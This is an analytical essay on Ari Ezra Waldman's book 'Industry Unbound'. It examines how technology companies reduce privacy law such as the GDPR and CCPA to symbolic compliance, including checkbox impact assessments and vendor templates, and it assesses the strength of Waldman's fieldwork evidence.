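# Ari Ezra Waldman's "Industry Unbound" (2021) on how technology companies handle privacy law

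## What did Waldman set out to explain, and how was the research done?

*Industry Unbound* (2021) is about what technology companies do with privacy laws after legislatures pass them. Its author, Ari Ezra Waldman, earned a law degree at Harvard in 2005 and a doctorate in sociology at Columbia in 2015, and was teaching law and computer science at Northeastern University when the book came out. The book's starting point is that privacy laws multiply and companies hire more and more people to apply them, yet, on Waldman's account, the products hardly change.

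Two laws and one agency come up throughout the book. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right to see, correct and delete data about them. It also requires companies to keep records and write privacy impact assessments, in which staff describe the privacy risks of a product or data use before it begins. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, provides similar protections for that state's residents. The United States had no general federal privacy statute, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency with power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, became the country's privacy enforcer by default. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, points out that company lawyers now study FTC settlements as a kind of case law.

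Between 2018 and 2020, by Waldman's count, members of the US Congress introduced nine comprehensive privacy bills, and forty-two proposals and two ballot initiatives appeared in twenty-eight states. The privacy workforce had also grown. The chief privacy officer, the executive in charge of a company's privacy work, first appeared in finance and health care in the 1990s. In December 2018, Waldman searched LinkedIn and found 47,164 people who listed that job or another management post in privacy, a figure he offers only as a rough measure. He calls such people "privacy professionals", meaning employees whose job is to interpret and carry out privacy law inside a company.

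Waldman contrasts companies' privacy efforts with their products. Microsoft has an experienced privacy team, but Windows 10 still gathered data on its users' browsing, locations and travel routes. Facebook tracked people across most of the internet as well as on its own sites. Waldman treats products such as the Firefox browser, the DuckDuckGo search engine and the Signal messaging app as exceptions.

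Waldman got the idea for the book from emails he received as the GDPR's start date approached. Between March and May 2018, fifty-seven companies sent him fifty-nine emails, almost all of which opened by claiming to care about his privacy. Thirty-three also told him that he was in control. Waldman concluded that he and the companies meant different things by the same words. To the companies, caring meant giving him control, and privacy meant giving him choices. Waldman calls this view privacy-as-control, the idea that privacy consists in individuals choosing what to disclose, when and to whom. A company can fully respect privacy in this sense and still collect everything its users click "agree" to.

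Waldman then asked an acquaintance at Facebook whether Mark Zuckerberg really cared about privacy. The acquaintance said it was his own job to make sure of that. He pointed to the site's privacy settings and his team's efforts to prevent another Cambridge Analytica, the scandal in which a political data firm obtained information on 87 million users without their knowledge. Waldman asked about the argument Facebook's lawyers had made to the FTC that those users had consented. After a silence, the acquaintance replied that nobody always lives up to their standards.

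Waldman finds greed too simple an explanation for how technology companies handle privacy law. He writes that there is plenty of it, and some executives told him outright that strong privacy law was bad for business. But the engineers mostly wanted interesting problems to solve, and the privacy professionals wanted to get their companies to comply. Waldman therefore studies what he calls the social practice of privacy law, meaning what people in companies do when they carry out the law, as distinct from what the statutes say. He argues that companies steer their staff through "coercive bureaucracy", his term for reporting lines, budgets, divisions of work and pressures that lead away from stronger protection. The staff repeat the same narrow tasks and come to mistake them for privacy law itself. He calls these tasks performances, but he does not mean that anybody is faking.

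### The fieldwork

The research took nearly four years. Waldman interviewed current and former employees of large and medium-sized technology companies, start-up founders and their investors, and in-house and outside lawyers. He surveyed privacy professionals and software engineers, and read companies' internal protocols, legal arguments, and public statements. He also coded the industry's own literature inductively, drawing his categories from the texts rather than starting with a fixed list.

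Paul Ohm (2022) writes in *Why Bad Privacy Happens to Good People*, a review for the law journal *Jotwell*, that Waldman conducted 125 interviews and went to product design meetings, industry conferences and company break rooms. ZDNET's *Industry Unbound, book review* reports that he embedded himself in three unnamed companies. In their review *Plus ça change*, the legal scholars Cofone and Lalande write that he interviewed or observed ninety engineers, coders, designers and other technologists. Because the ninety include people he only observed, subtracting them from the 125 wouldn't give the number of lawyers and privacy professionals he interviewed.

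Waldman's argument depends more on what he watched and read than on the number of interviews he conducted. In *Ari Waldman Interview*, a conversation with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, he describes spending more than a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized company. The team produced many reports, policies, reviews and impact assessments. Waldman read them all and found that nearly everything concerned giving users more choices, through clearer privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie settings. Yet when team members talked about why they had gone into privacy work, they took for granted a much broader idea of privacy. He would have missed this gap if he had only interviewed them, and from the documents alone he might have concluded that the staff themselves saw privacy as a matter of user choice.

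Waldman's 2020 article, from the same line of research, gives the clearest account of how he found his interviewees. Between 2017 and 2019 he went to privacy industry conferences, including the national conference of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the field's trade association. There he arranged or held semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings set topics and follows up freely. He also sent a survey to technology companies and to the vendors that sell them compliance services. Some interviewees had their employer's permission to speak on the record, while others spoke anonymously under confidentiality agreements. For an earlier set of interviews, with engineers among others, Waldman began with snowball sampling, where each interviewee suggests the next. He then recruited more randomly at engineering conferences and through mailing lists to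 offset the bias. He disclosed that the organisers of three of the conferences had paid for his travel.

Not all of this applies to the book. The article's interviewees worked in aerospace, retail, finance and travel as well as technology, whereas the book's description of its fieldwork names only technology companies, start-ups and the lawyers and investors around them. The book also draws on more people and a longer period of research. Waldman probably gained access in the same general way, through conferences and personal introductions, since *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (Waldman 2022) describes the articles and the book as one series of projects.

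Recruiting people through privacy conferences and snowball sampling biases the sample, though the direction of the bias isn't obvious. People at privacy conferences tend to come from companies that will pay for the trip, so the worst offenders may be missing. Snowball sampling tends to gather people who know one another and may share complaints. Waldman worried about a different problem, social desirability bias, which is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. In the article, he countered it by sitting in on webinars and reading what privacy professionals and their vendors write for each other.

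The need for access also limits which companies researchers can study. Scheuerman (2024), who has studied industry work on responsible AI, writes that outside researchers have difficulty getting into technology companies and often have to promise anonymity to do so. Readers can't check the companies Waldman leaves unnamed against their public record, or judge whether they are typical.

### A day at one company

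The first chapter, "A Day at the Office", recounts a visit to a technology company, where Waldman meets the chief privacy officer, a director of privacy, a privacy analyst, the general counsel, a chief risk officer, privacy lawyers and software engineers. Cofone and Lalande found it striking that these people do not agree on what privacy is. Several equate it with cybersecurity, encryption or transparency, and none comes closer to a fuller notion than user choice and control. One product manager called privacy important but admitted having "no idea what it means" beyond keeping everything secure.

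Mistaking privacy for security leaves out what Waldman cares about, which is how much data a company collects and what it does with that data. Security only keeps outsiders away from data the company holds. An engineer who takes privacy to mean encryption can do the job perfectly without changing how much data the company collects.

Disagreement among a company's staff about what privacy means is weaker evidence, because it may only reflect disagreement among scholars and the public, which the reviewers Cofone and Lalande acknowledge. They think privacy professionals make too much of the point, because repeating that privacy "means different things to different people" suggests that it has no substance and that no one could be held to it. They have a point, but the uniformity of the work is stronger evidence. If staff hold many views of privacy and their work reflects only choice and security,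 then something must narrow those views before they reach the work. Waldman raises the question of what does this in the chapter and answers it in the rest of the book, which covers how companies talk about privacy, comply with the law and design products.

### The earlier and sunnier study

Before Waldman, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had studied how companies handle privacy law for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), and had reached more favourable conclusions. Their research centred on chief privacy officers whom others in the field recognised as leaders. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, describe it as qualitative work using interviews and questionnaires. Waldman counts nine of these officers, all at multinational corporations. They treated the law as a minimum and aimed to do more than it required. Several Americans among them described themselves as stewards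 of other people's data, and some saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers, employees and society.

Ohm calls Waldman's book a "respectful corrective" to this picture, but Waldman at first presented his work as an addition to it. In *Digging deeper into 'Privacy on the Ground'*, an IAPP report on the early research, Pfeifle quotes him saying that Bamberger and Mulligan had pioneered the field and that he was building on their work by going to the engineers. He also told Pfeifle that even companies that did great work on privacy did not always get it as far as the design meeting.

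The answers therefore depend a good deal on who is interviewed. The most admired privacy officers tend to come from the best-run offices and are practised at describing them well. Engineers at the same company may give a different account, and both accounts can be true. Waldman comes close to saying this in the 2020 article, where he reports that privacy officers had a robust idea of privacy, thought about trust and wrote company-wide rules, while many engineers made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first.

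It doesn't explain everything, because the book also finds fault with the privacy offices. For example, when Waldman asked the medium-sized company's team why all their work was about choice, one answer was that more readable privacy policies enhance trust. An interviewer interested in how privacy officers understand their role could reasonably record that as a commitment to trust. Waldman, who had the team's documents, took it as an excuse made up after the fact. The two studies would reach different conclusions about the same person because one is about what privacy professionals aim to do and the other is about what they produce.

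Timing also matters, because Bamberger and Mulligan's book came out before the GDPR took effect and before the hiring that came with it. A well-known pioneer who had the chief executive's attention and an analyst filling in GDPR forms in 2018 may have little in common except that both worked in privacy. The two projects differ in their interviewees, period, material and standard of judgment, and nobody has gone back to the same companies to separate the effects of these differences.

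### What 125 interviews can and cannot establish

Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing how something happens. If Waldman watches a design meeting held without the privacy staff, and an engineer tells him that privacy is somebody else's job, he has seen one way a legal duty fails to affect a product. One well-documented case is enough to show that this happens, and he has more than one.

Measuring how common the mechanism is would require a different study, with a defined population of companies and a sample chosen by someone other than the companies. Waldman concedes in the conclusion that not all technology companies use all of the tactics he describes: "some use a few, some use more, some use none". In the book's one-page summary he makes a broader claim, that work against privacy is "routinized throughout the information industry", but the concession fits the evidence better. He also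 found in the early interviews that companies varied. He told Pfeifle that some followed their privacy checklists while in others "no one really cared", and that the biggest difference was how strongly a company's leaders backed the rules.

*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), an independent interview study of thirty practitioners from nine countries, also records both good and bad climates for privacy inside organisations. Samarin and colleagues (2025), who interviewed privacy engineers in the United States, still found little empirical knowledge about who does this work and how they do it effectively. Neither study estimates how common good or bad climates are, and no such estimate exists yet.

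The harm to privacy is even harder to establish. In posing his opening puzzle, Waldman assumes that law and privacy staff have made almost no difference to products, and his evidence is a list of invasive products. The list shows that privacy is in poor shape, but not how much worse the same products would have been without the GDPR or the people he interviewed. It also leaves out any bad feature that a privacy professional talked a company out of. To measure the effect of law and staff, researchers would have to compare what products collect before and after a law, or across companies with strong and weak privacy teams.

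Legal scholars have generally received the book warmly. Ohm praises the rigour of the fieldwork, and Waldman's CV lists Erika Douglas's 2022 review in *Law & Society Review* as favourable. Solove, who thinks better of privacy programmes than Waldman does, still calls it essential reading. Cofone and Lalande make the most pointed objection to its scope, which is that Waldman never marks the limits of the "information industry". He defines it as the companies that collect, process and use personal data for profit. Supermarkets with loyalty cards, airlines and banks all fit that definition, but he did his fieldwork in technology companies. The two reviewers mean this partly as a compliment. They suggest that because nearly all of capitalism now runs on data, the book may be a case study of a problem that covers the whole economy. That may be true, but a supermarket makes most of its money from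 groceries, and we cannot tell from Waldman's interviews whether its privacy staff work under the same pressures as those at a company that makes its money from data.

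## How does a legal duty become paperwork?

Waldman's account of how privacy law loses its force begins with the definition of privacy. Under privacy-as-control, a notice and a consent button are enough, and US law has mostly required the same. In the 2020 article, Waldman writes that a company could traditionally avoid liability by posting a privacy policy that described its practices, and that the FTC's clearest rule was not to lie.

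This kind of control requires more effort than people can manage. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher, estimated that an average user would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog argues that "control doesn't scale", because people can manage one such choice but not hundreds. Companies still favour the idea. In his 2018 testimony to the US Senate, Mark Zuckerberg referred fifty-three times to giving users more choice and control. Courts can also use the idea to decide lawsuits. In 1995 an Illinois appeals court rejected a privacy claim against American Express, which rented out its cardholders' purchase histories, because the cardholders had given the company the information voluntarily.

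Waldman argues that companies work to keep this view dominant. They fund academic research, insist on approving papers before publication and threaten to cut off researchers' access to data. Inside the company, executives set the privacy team's agenda. Senior lawyers base their legal strategy on a narrow definition of privacy and give junior colleagues no chance to suggest a broader one. Facebook's argument to the FTC after Cambridge Analytica that users had consented fits this pattern.

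The 2020 article adds the example of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank that gets almost all its money from large technology companies. In 2013 it reported that there was no evidence of privacy harms from the commercial use of big data, and it warned against regulation that would hold back innovation. This shows that the industry funded such arguments, but not that the funding changed anyone's mind. Privacy-as-control also has a respectable history outside the industry. The legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy in similar terms in 1967, and California's legislature declared in the CCPA that consumers "should be able to exercise control over their personal information". Waldman lists greater user control among the goals of privacy law in the 2020 article. The idea already existed and suited companies, which had the means to keep repeating it.

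The narrow definition can't be the whole explanation, because the GDPR imposes duties beyond notice and consent, such as privacy impact assessments. To explain how these duties lose their force, Waldman borrows a theory from the study of employment law.

### Edelman's theory

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, asked why racial and sexual inequality at work had persisted for fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Waldman summarises her answer from *Working Law* (2016), which is that organisations shape the meaning of the law meant to govern them. She calls this process legal endogeneity.

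Title VII of the Act bans discrimination in employment, but it doesn't define discrimination or set out how courts should recognise it. Personnel staff and company lawyers, who saw their job as protecting the employer from lawsuits, decided how to respond. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures. Some of these measures did good, but a company could write a policy and never enforce it, or set up a review board that turned down every complaint. Edelman calls such structures symbolic when they look like compliance with the law but have none of its substance.

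People then applied the law day to day through these structures. An employee with a complaint went first to a diversity officer on the company's payroll, and then through a procedure that resembled a court's but gave her few of a court's protections. The aims also changed, as managers began to speak of "diversity", which could include dress and communication style as well as race and sex, and defended it as good for profits. Edelman calls this recasting of legal duties in terms of business aims "managerialization".

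Employees who took the procedures as a sign of fairness were less likely to sue. Edelman found that when they did sue, judges came to rely on the same procedures. At first judges only mentioned that an employer had a complaints process. Later they treated it as relevant evidence, and eventually some treated its existence as enough to show that the employer had not discriminated. Courts thus made procedures designed by employers part of the law, and the Supreme Court encouraged this. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it held that a grievance procedure did not protect an employer automatically, but suggested that a better one might have helped. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it gave employers a defence if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use their procedures.

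### The impact assessment, step by step

Waldman argues that privacy law is going through the same six-step process: vague or procedural rules, a focus on risk to the company, symbols of compliance, managerialization, a belief that these symbols amount to compliance, and deference to them by regulators and courts. The GDPR's impact assessment goes through all six. His fieldwork documents the middle steps, while the first and last rest on his reading of the law.

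Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an assessment before it processes data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Under Article 36, if the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. The company itself decides, at least at first, whether a risk is high and whether its safeguards are good enough. If it finds no serious risk, the regulator may never hear of the product. The duty is also procedural, since it requires the company to produce a document.

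Under the GDPR, risk means risk to the people whose data a company uses. Yet in his interview with Solove, Waldman says that every privacy professional described impact assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as an investigation or a lawsuit. He had heard the same from a small group of lawyers and privacy professionals at conferences in 2017 and 2018. All of them knew that the law meant risk to individuals, but a deputy general counsel said that many of the programmes he had seen dealt with "organizational risks", such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Waldman grants that this focus is useful, since a possible fine of 4 percent of global revenue gets executives to listen. But an assessment of risk to the company will rate a practice as safe if it harms people but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or an investigation.

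The best evidence is for the third step, where the assessment becomes a symbol. At two companies that Waldman observed, it had shrunk to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. At one of them, engineers were told to "just check 'no'" in every box, indicating that their work posed no risk to privacy. The GDPR requires a full assessment only where the risk is likely to be high, so a company needs a quick way to sort its projects, and a short form can serve that purpose. But when the answers are settled in advance, every project passes, and the people who could reduce the risks never learn of them.

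The privacy professionals and lawyers who wrote the chart told Waldman that they "had to make things easy for engineers who don't understand privacy". The chart is a small example of managerialization, since it turned a duty to examine risks into a problem of saving engineers' time. In the 2020 article, a former Google employee similarly recalled their manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Two people who had worked at Google also recalled that the privacy team didn't want to get in the way of new designs.

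The evidence is less direct for the fifth step, the belief that symbols are compliance. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with a New York executive who told Waldman, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Waldman takes this as a sign that people confuse records with obedience to the law. It could equally mean the opposite, because someone who keeps a log for protection may know that it isn't the same as good conduct. The evidence about the public is better. In surveys by the communication scholar Joseph Turow and colleagues, more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their information with anyone. But those surveys were about privacy policies, and most people have never seen an impact assessment. Waldman argues that a company with a completed assessment on file can put a complainant or regulator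 on the defensive, which may discourage them from pursuing the matter. That is plausible, but he doesn't show it happening.

In the sixth step, a court or regulator would accept a hollow assessment as proof that a company had obeyed the law. Waldman cites no decision in which this happened. He notes that the GDPR requires the assessment, and writes that completing one can protect a company from liability even when the processing is high-risk. That overstates the protection, because Article 35 grants no immunity and a company that has done its assessment must still obey the rest of the regulation.

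### The vendors

Waldman told Solove that big companies hand much of their GDPR compliance to outside vendors, whose standard forms arrive more than half complete. The company's compliance officers then add a few details. He compares the result to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made story. The vendor business grew quickly around the time the GDPR took effect. The IAPP's directory of privacy technology vendors listed 51 firms in 2017 and 192 in 2018.

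A vendor that writes a form for hundreds of customers can't know what any one product does, so the form can include only general questions. Waldman argues that software narrows privacy further, to whatever programmers can put into code. Vendors also spread the same forms from company to company. Once most of an industry uses similar checklists, a company looks responsible for using them and eccentric for doing something more demanding.

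Waldman's evidence here comes from interviews, product demonstrations and advertising. One vendor called its product "GDPR Accelerator" and promised compliance "in record time". Another stressed how much time and money customers would save preparing for audits. Advertising is good evidence of what vendors think customers want, but it doesn't show how customers use the product. A small company with no privacy lawyer might ask better questions with a template it bought than without one, and Waldman accepts that checklists aren't harmful in themselves.

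### Do vague rules stay vague?

Some legal scholars doubt that the rules are as vague as Waldman claims. Margot Kaminski argues that the GDPR's broad terms become clear when lawyers read them with the reports of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. On this view, a broad law that officials fill in over time is working as designed. Solove and Hartzog make a similar case for the United States. The FTC has never defined "adequate" notice, but a lawyer can work out much of its meaning from the agency's accumulated orders. They argue that in data security, the FTC began with a general standard and built up specific rules.

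Waldman replies that companies interpret the law before the authorities do. Companies have to act as soon as a law takes effect, while official decisions follow long investigations and lawsuits, and the FTC brings only about ten privacy cases a year. By the time an authority rules, companies have built their products and procedures around their own reading. He also finds some of the guidance no clearer than the law. For example, the GDPR requires "privacy by design", but guidance from the Board's predecessor said little more than that companies which put privacy at the forefront of product development would be well placed to comply.

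The reply was strongest when Waldman made it, less than two years after the GDPR took effect. It weakens as guidance and decisions accumulate, and even in 2020 he could cite useful guidance. For instance, the British regulator had listed acceptable ways to obtain consent, including a choice between two equally prominent options. One chief privacy officer told him that clear rules would help, because it is easier to argue for privacy when you can tell executives that the company has no choice.

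Neither side's argument explains the chart on the engineers' desks, though. Article 35 may be vague, but nobody could read it as requiring "no" in every box. Waldman treats vague rules and procedural rules as two parts of one problem, but better guidance helps only with the vague ones. A regulator can specify a required document in great detail and still receive one that had no effect on the product.

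### How far do regulators defer?

Edelman could support her last step with decades of court decisions. Waldman had much less evidence, and he concedes that legal endogeneity in privacy "remains difficult to assess" while the laws are so new.

Waldman's strongest evidence is how the FTC checks on companies that have settled privacy cases. Its orders often require a report from an independent assessor about every two years. These assessments are unrelated to the GDPR's impact assessments, and they are weaker than audits because the assessor may rely on what management says. Google's report for 2011 and 2012 found that the company had a process to identify "reasonably foreseeable, material risks", wording that followed the FTC's order. It cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Citing the US government's 2019 complaint against Facebook, Waldman writes that this system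 allowed the company to routinely lie to the FTC. The settlement that followed still let the assessor rely entirely on documents from Facebook.

This comes close to deference, but the same episode counts against the claim. The government sued Facebook in 2019 even though the company had been submitting its reports, so the reports at most delayed enforcement. Waldman's other examples are weaker. He notes that the FTC mentioned a privacy seal held by the online shop Toysmart and measured companies' data security against industry standards, but in each case the FTC was bringing a complaint against the company. On Edelman's scale, most of these examples show regulators mentioning industry practices or treating them as relevant. Nothing in the article resembles *Faragher*, where having a procedure could win the case. The evidence for the sixth step supports a warning about where privacy law might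 go, and Waldman himself says the process is incomplete.

### California's risk assessments

California has since written its own version of the duty. The CCPA, which voters amended in 2020, requires a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), to make rules for businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy. Under those rules, a business must weigh the benefits of the processing, including the benefits to itself, against the risks to consumers, with the "goal of restricting or prohibiting" the processing if the risks are greater. The CPPA's *Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), an early draft of the rules, quotes this part of the law. The final rules took effect in January 2026.

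They require much more than a chart. According to an October 2025 article in the National Law Review, the business must involve the staff whose work includes the processing, such as the person who decided how to collect the data. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that a senior executive must certify the assessment. The business must finish it before the processing starts, review it at least every three years and keep it for at least five. An executive who has to sign has some reason to ask why every answer is "no". Still, the market for forms will probably continue. The law firm Ogletree warns clients that an assessment should not be "a mere formality", but it also suggests an internal template and points out that businesses can reuse assessments they made for other laws. That advice is sensible, but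 following it also spreads standard forms.

The regulator will routinely see much less than the business writes. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) says that by 1 April 2028 businesses must submit an attestation that they completed the required assessments and a summary of information about them. Ogletree's list of what businesses must submit includes a contact person, the period covered and the number of assessments. A careful assessment and a superficial one would look much the same in such a summary. The agency can demand the full reports, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) explains, so effective oversight depends largely on how often it asks for them and whether its staff have time to read them.

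The National Law Review quotes the final rules: "The goal of a risk assessment is restricting or prohibiting the processing" if the risks outweigh the benefits. That sentence sets a goal, but it doesn't require a business to stop when its own assessment finds that the risks are greater. The business also weighs the risks and benefits itself, and its own profits count among the benefits. Under the GDPR, a company that finds a high risk it can't reduce has to consult the regulator before it goes ahead, whereas the California agency gets its summary afterwards.

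## Why do employees who care about privacy go along with it?

Many of the people who fill in these forms went into privacy work because they believe in it. In a talk that ZDNET quotes, Waldman called them "an army of foot soldiers" who think they belong to the resistance. He explains their cooperation by coercive bureaucracy and performance, which strengthen each other. Managers set tasks that staff repeat and come to mistake for privacy law. Staff who think of privacy law as notices and records then write policies and train recruits accordingly, so managers hardly need to press them.

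Employees don't have to act in bad faith for this to happen. Waldman calls the result "more dangerous than mere bad faith", since their work serves the company's interest in data whatever they intend. Employees who fill in the same template will produce much the same document, whether they are idealists or cynics. Waldman blames managers more. He writes that part of the effect arises organically, because any law that passes through a company takes on the company's priorities, but that managers then amplify it by undercutting the privacy staff. Supporting that claim about managers requires showing that somebody meant to weaken the privacy office, and there is less evidence of that.

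*Privacy, Practice, and Performance* sets out Waldman's theory more fully. It draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used the word "performative" for speech that brings about what it describes, such as a promise, and on Judith Butler, who argued that people construct gender by repeatedly dressing, speaking and moving in certain ways. Waldman thinks habit can construct law in the same way. Repetition makes a practice feel normal, and people then assume that what is common is right. He cites research on workers who kept cutting corners and ignoring risks until they no longer saw anything wrong with it. Similarly, he argues, someone who completes enough impact assessments comes to believe that privacy law consists of filling in documents.

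Waldman extends the argument to legislatures. Ten recent US privacy bills would have required some or all of the internal measures, such as training and risk analyses, that companies and the FTC had already made routine. Waldman takes this as the best evidence that practice had shaped lawmakers' idea of privacy law. But lawmakers may copy existing practice because it is easy or because companies lobby for it, and Waldman mentions caution and lack of imagination as possible reasons. The bills show that the practices came before the law, but not that lawmakers adopted them out of habit.

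### How companies steer privacy staff

Waldman writes that companies often give control of the privacy budget to the legal, compliance or technology department, which leaves the privacy office dependent on people with other priorities. He cites a 2014 IAPP survey of Fortune 1000 companies, in which 80 percent of privacy budgets went on salaries, legal counsel, software and overheads, and only 1 or 2 percent each on monitoring and investigations. Companies therefore spent little on checking what they did with data, but the figures don't show that anybody moved money away from privacy, since most offices spend most of their money on staff.

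Reporting lines matter because they determine who judges the work. Many companies put the chief privacy officer low in the hierarchy or inside a risk or compliance department. An officer who answers to the general counsel has a boss whose job is to minimise the company's legal risk. Even a boss who isn't hostile to privacy can treat a product as acceptable once that risk is low. In the same survey, privacy leaders reported the most control over areas such as training, policy drafting and travel, and far less over audits, data inventories and technology. This supports Waldman better than the budget figures do, because a privacy office needs audits and inventories to find out what the company collects. But the evidence is old, dating from four years before the GDPR took effect.

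Companies also separate the privacy department from the teams that build products, so even a large department that looks impressive can have little effect on what the company makes. According to Cofone and Lalande, product teams leave out privacy staff and lawyers because they think these colleagues lack technical skills or will hinder innovation. A lawyer who first sees a product when it is nearly finished can rewrite its privacy policy but will struggle to change what data it collects.

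But inviting the privacy staff may not be enough. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which thirty professional developers had to write GDPR-compliant software. Most of the results did not comply, even when the developers received explicit privacy reminders and could consult an expert. A laboratory has no privacy budget or chief privacy officer, so some of the failure Waldman attributes to bureaucracy probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

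Pressure to be a "team player" is harder to observe than a budget or an organisation chart. Cofone and Lalande say the phrase is a euphemism for someone who doesn't delay innovation by raising privacy concerns. Employees who want to advance can learn this without being told. Waldman thinks fear of dismissal adds to the pressure. His examples include a Facebook engineer who collected evidence that the company favoured conservative accounts, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who said Google fired her over a paper on language models. Neither was a privacy officer who had objected to a product. The cases suggest that large technology companies punish some kinds of dissent, but Waldman has to infer that they silence privacy staff.

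In his Jotwell review, Ohm highlights two "traps" from the book that affect individual employees. In the "expertise trap", a company confines people to narrow specialities, so a privacy lawyer who questions an engineering decision seems to be speaking outside her field. The "access trap" is the belief that advocates should be selective about which violations they challenge, because someone who complains about every one will be excluded from the discussion.

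Both traps contain sensible advice. Lawyers usually know less about databases than engineers, and colleagues stop listening to someone who objects to everything. But the reason for keeping quiet about one product applies equally to the next, so an advocate can protect her access for years without using it. A researcher would need a record of which battles advocates chose and which they won to tell the trap from good tactics. Ohm looks instead at the outcome at Facebook, which hired four prominent privacy advocates after Cambridge Analytica, and sees little sign that they changed the company's direction. His main evidence is the whistle-blower Frances Haugen's disclosures two years later, which he admits were not primarily about privacy. The disclosures also can't show what the four may have prevented.

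### What engineers can code

Software engineers consistently told Waldman that they needed goals they could code for. Encryption meets that need because an engineer can write, test and finish it. Users' expectations about their data, or what another company might later do with it, can't be reduced to code in the same way. Cofone and Lalande report that privacy training therefore leaves these questions out.

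The division of work has a similar effect. Suppose one team writes the code that records a user's location and another writes the code that chooses advertisements. Neither team is responsible for asking whether the company should connect the two. Engineers with such narrow tasks come to see privacy as someone else's responsibility. Investors add to the problem by pressing for growth and user engagement. A start-up executive in New York told Waldman that "data means better targeting, which means more money". Waldman had argued in an earlier article from the same research, *Designing Without Privacy* (2017), that company structure and engineers' habits of thought keep privacy officers' broader ideas from spreading.

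Later research gives this part of the account some support. In *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed twelve user interface designers, all chosen because they advocated privacy. Even so, most of them described privacy mainly as protecting data from misuse, through measures such as encryption and access controls. One said that she could control the interface but not what the developers did behind it. Another found the GDPR harder to apply than accessibility standards, because good and bad examples of accessible design were easy to find. That complaint suggests that, apart from management pressure, some designers may neglect privacy because nobody has shown them what good privacy design looks like.

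### Who attends the design meetings

Of the ninety technologists Waldman interviewed or observed, seventeen were women, which he says is consistent with industry statistics. Many meetings consisted entirely of young men, groups he calls "broteams". He heard seven coders discuss their female colleagues in graphic sexual terms. On seven occasions, men in design meetings ignored women's ideas and then repeated them, and on thirteen, women were told that their design ideas had no merit.

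Waldman argues that women, LGBTQ people, people of colour and members of other marginalised groups are more aware of privacy risks because they have different experiences of harassment and privacy breaches. A team without them may not notice that a feature would help a stalker. Yao and colleagues' interviews with designers support the link between experience and concern. One designer now tells clients who want to collect too much data about a café that demanded her phone number and the flood of text messages she received that night.

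Waldman's observations are good evidence of how these teams treated women, but he infers the effect on products. Design meetings reject many ideas, so a count of how often men's ideas met the same response would show how much worse women fared. Testing the effect on products would require comparing what mixed and all-male teams build under similar managers. The inference also fits awkwardly with the rest of the book. If bureaucracy can neutralise privacy officers who care about privacy, it can presumably do the same to engineers who see a risk of stalking. Hiring more women would then change little unless they also had authority over the design.

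### The team whose work was all about choice

The gap between what employees believe and the work they do is clearest in the privacy team at the medium-sized company. Its members thought of privacy broadly but wrote almost entirely about user choice. They had published a report on transparency and written internal policies about letting users click "agree". Even the product review they called "comprehensive" covered only privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie consents.

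When Waldman asked about the gap, he got incredulous looks and several defences. Team members said that readable policies enhance trust, that transparency can't be bad, and that they met customers' expectations by giving them the tools to decide how their data would be used.

The point about expectations is stronger than Waldman allows. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, he cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which many people, asked to draw what privacy meant to them, drew control levers or wrote about a right to choose. A team that offers control therefore offers many customers what they say they want. The argument about trust is weaker, because a readable policy gives customers a reason to trust the company only if the practices it describes deserve trust, and the team's review didn't cover those practices.

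Waldman argues that companies habituate their staff into "false consciousness", a Marxist term for mistaken beliefs that lead people to serve interests opposed to their own. In the same interview with Solove, he also suggests cognitive dissonance, wilful blindness, or just a dislike of having one's inconsistencies pointed out. The difference matters because wilfully blind employees, unlike those with false consciousness, suspect that their work conflicts with their beliefs and avoid finding out. That comes close to the bad faith that Waldman says his argument doesn't depend on.

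### Habit or ordinary compromise?

The team may also have understood the conflict and accepted it as part of having a job. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a review of earlier research, includes the simpler explanation that assessments are weak because both in-house staff and outside consultants depend for their living on pleasing whoever pays them. Someone who knowingly compromised would write the same documents as someone who had been changed by habit.

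Employees who have compromised can usually name what they gave up, while habituated employees would find it odd to be asked. The team's incredulous looks are consistent with habit. But the team still had broad ideas of privacy, which habit should have narrowed. Waldman could reply that repetition narrows people's idea of privacy law without changing their personal idea of privacy. A researcher could check this by asking new recruits what the law requires, and again a few years later.

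A rejected proposal to collect less data would suggest that the team had compromised. If nobody had ever proposed it, habit would be more likely, although staff in the access trap would also keep quiet. A change of management would provide the best evidence. If the new bosses allowed different work, staff who had only compromised would start doing it, while habituated staff would go on improving the consent buttons.

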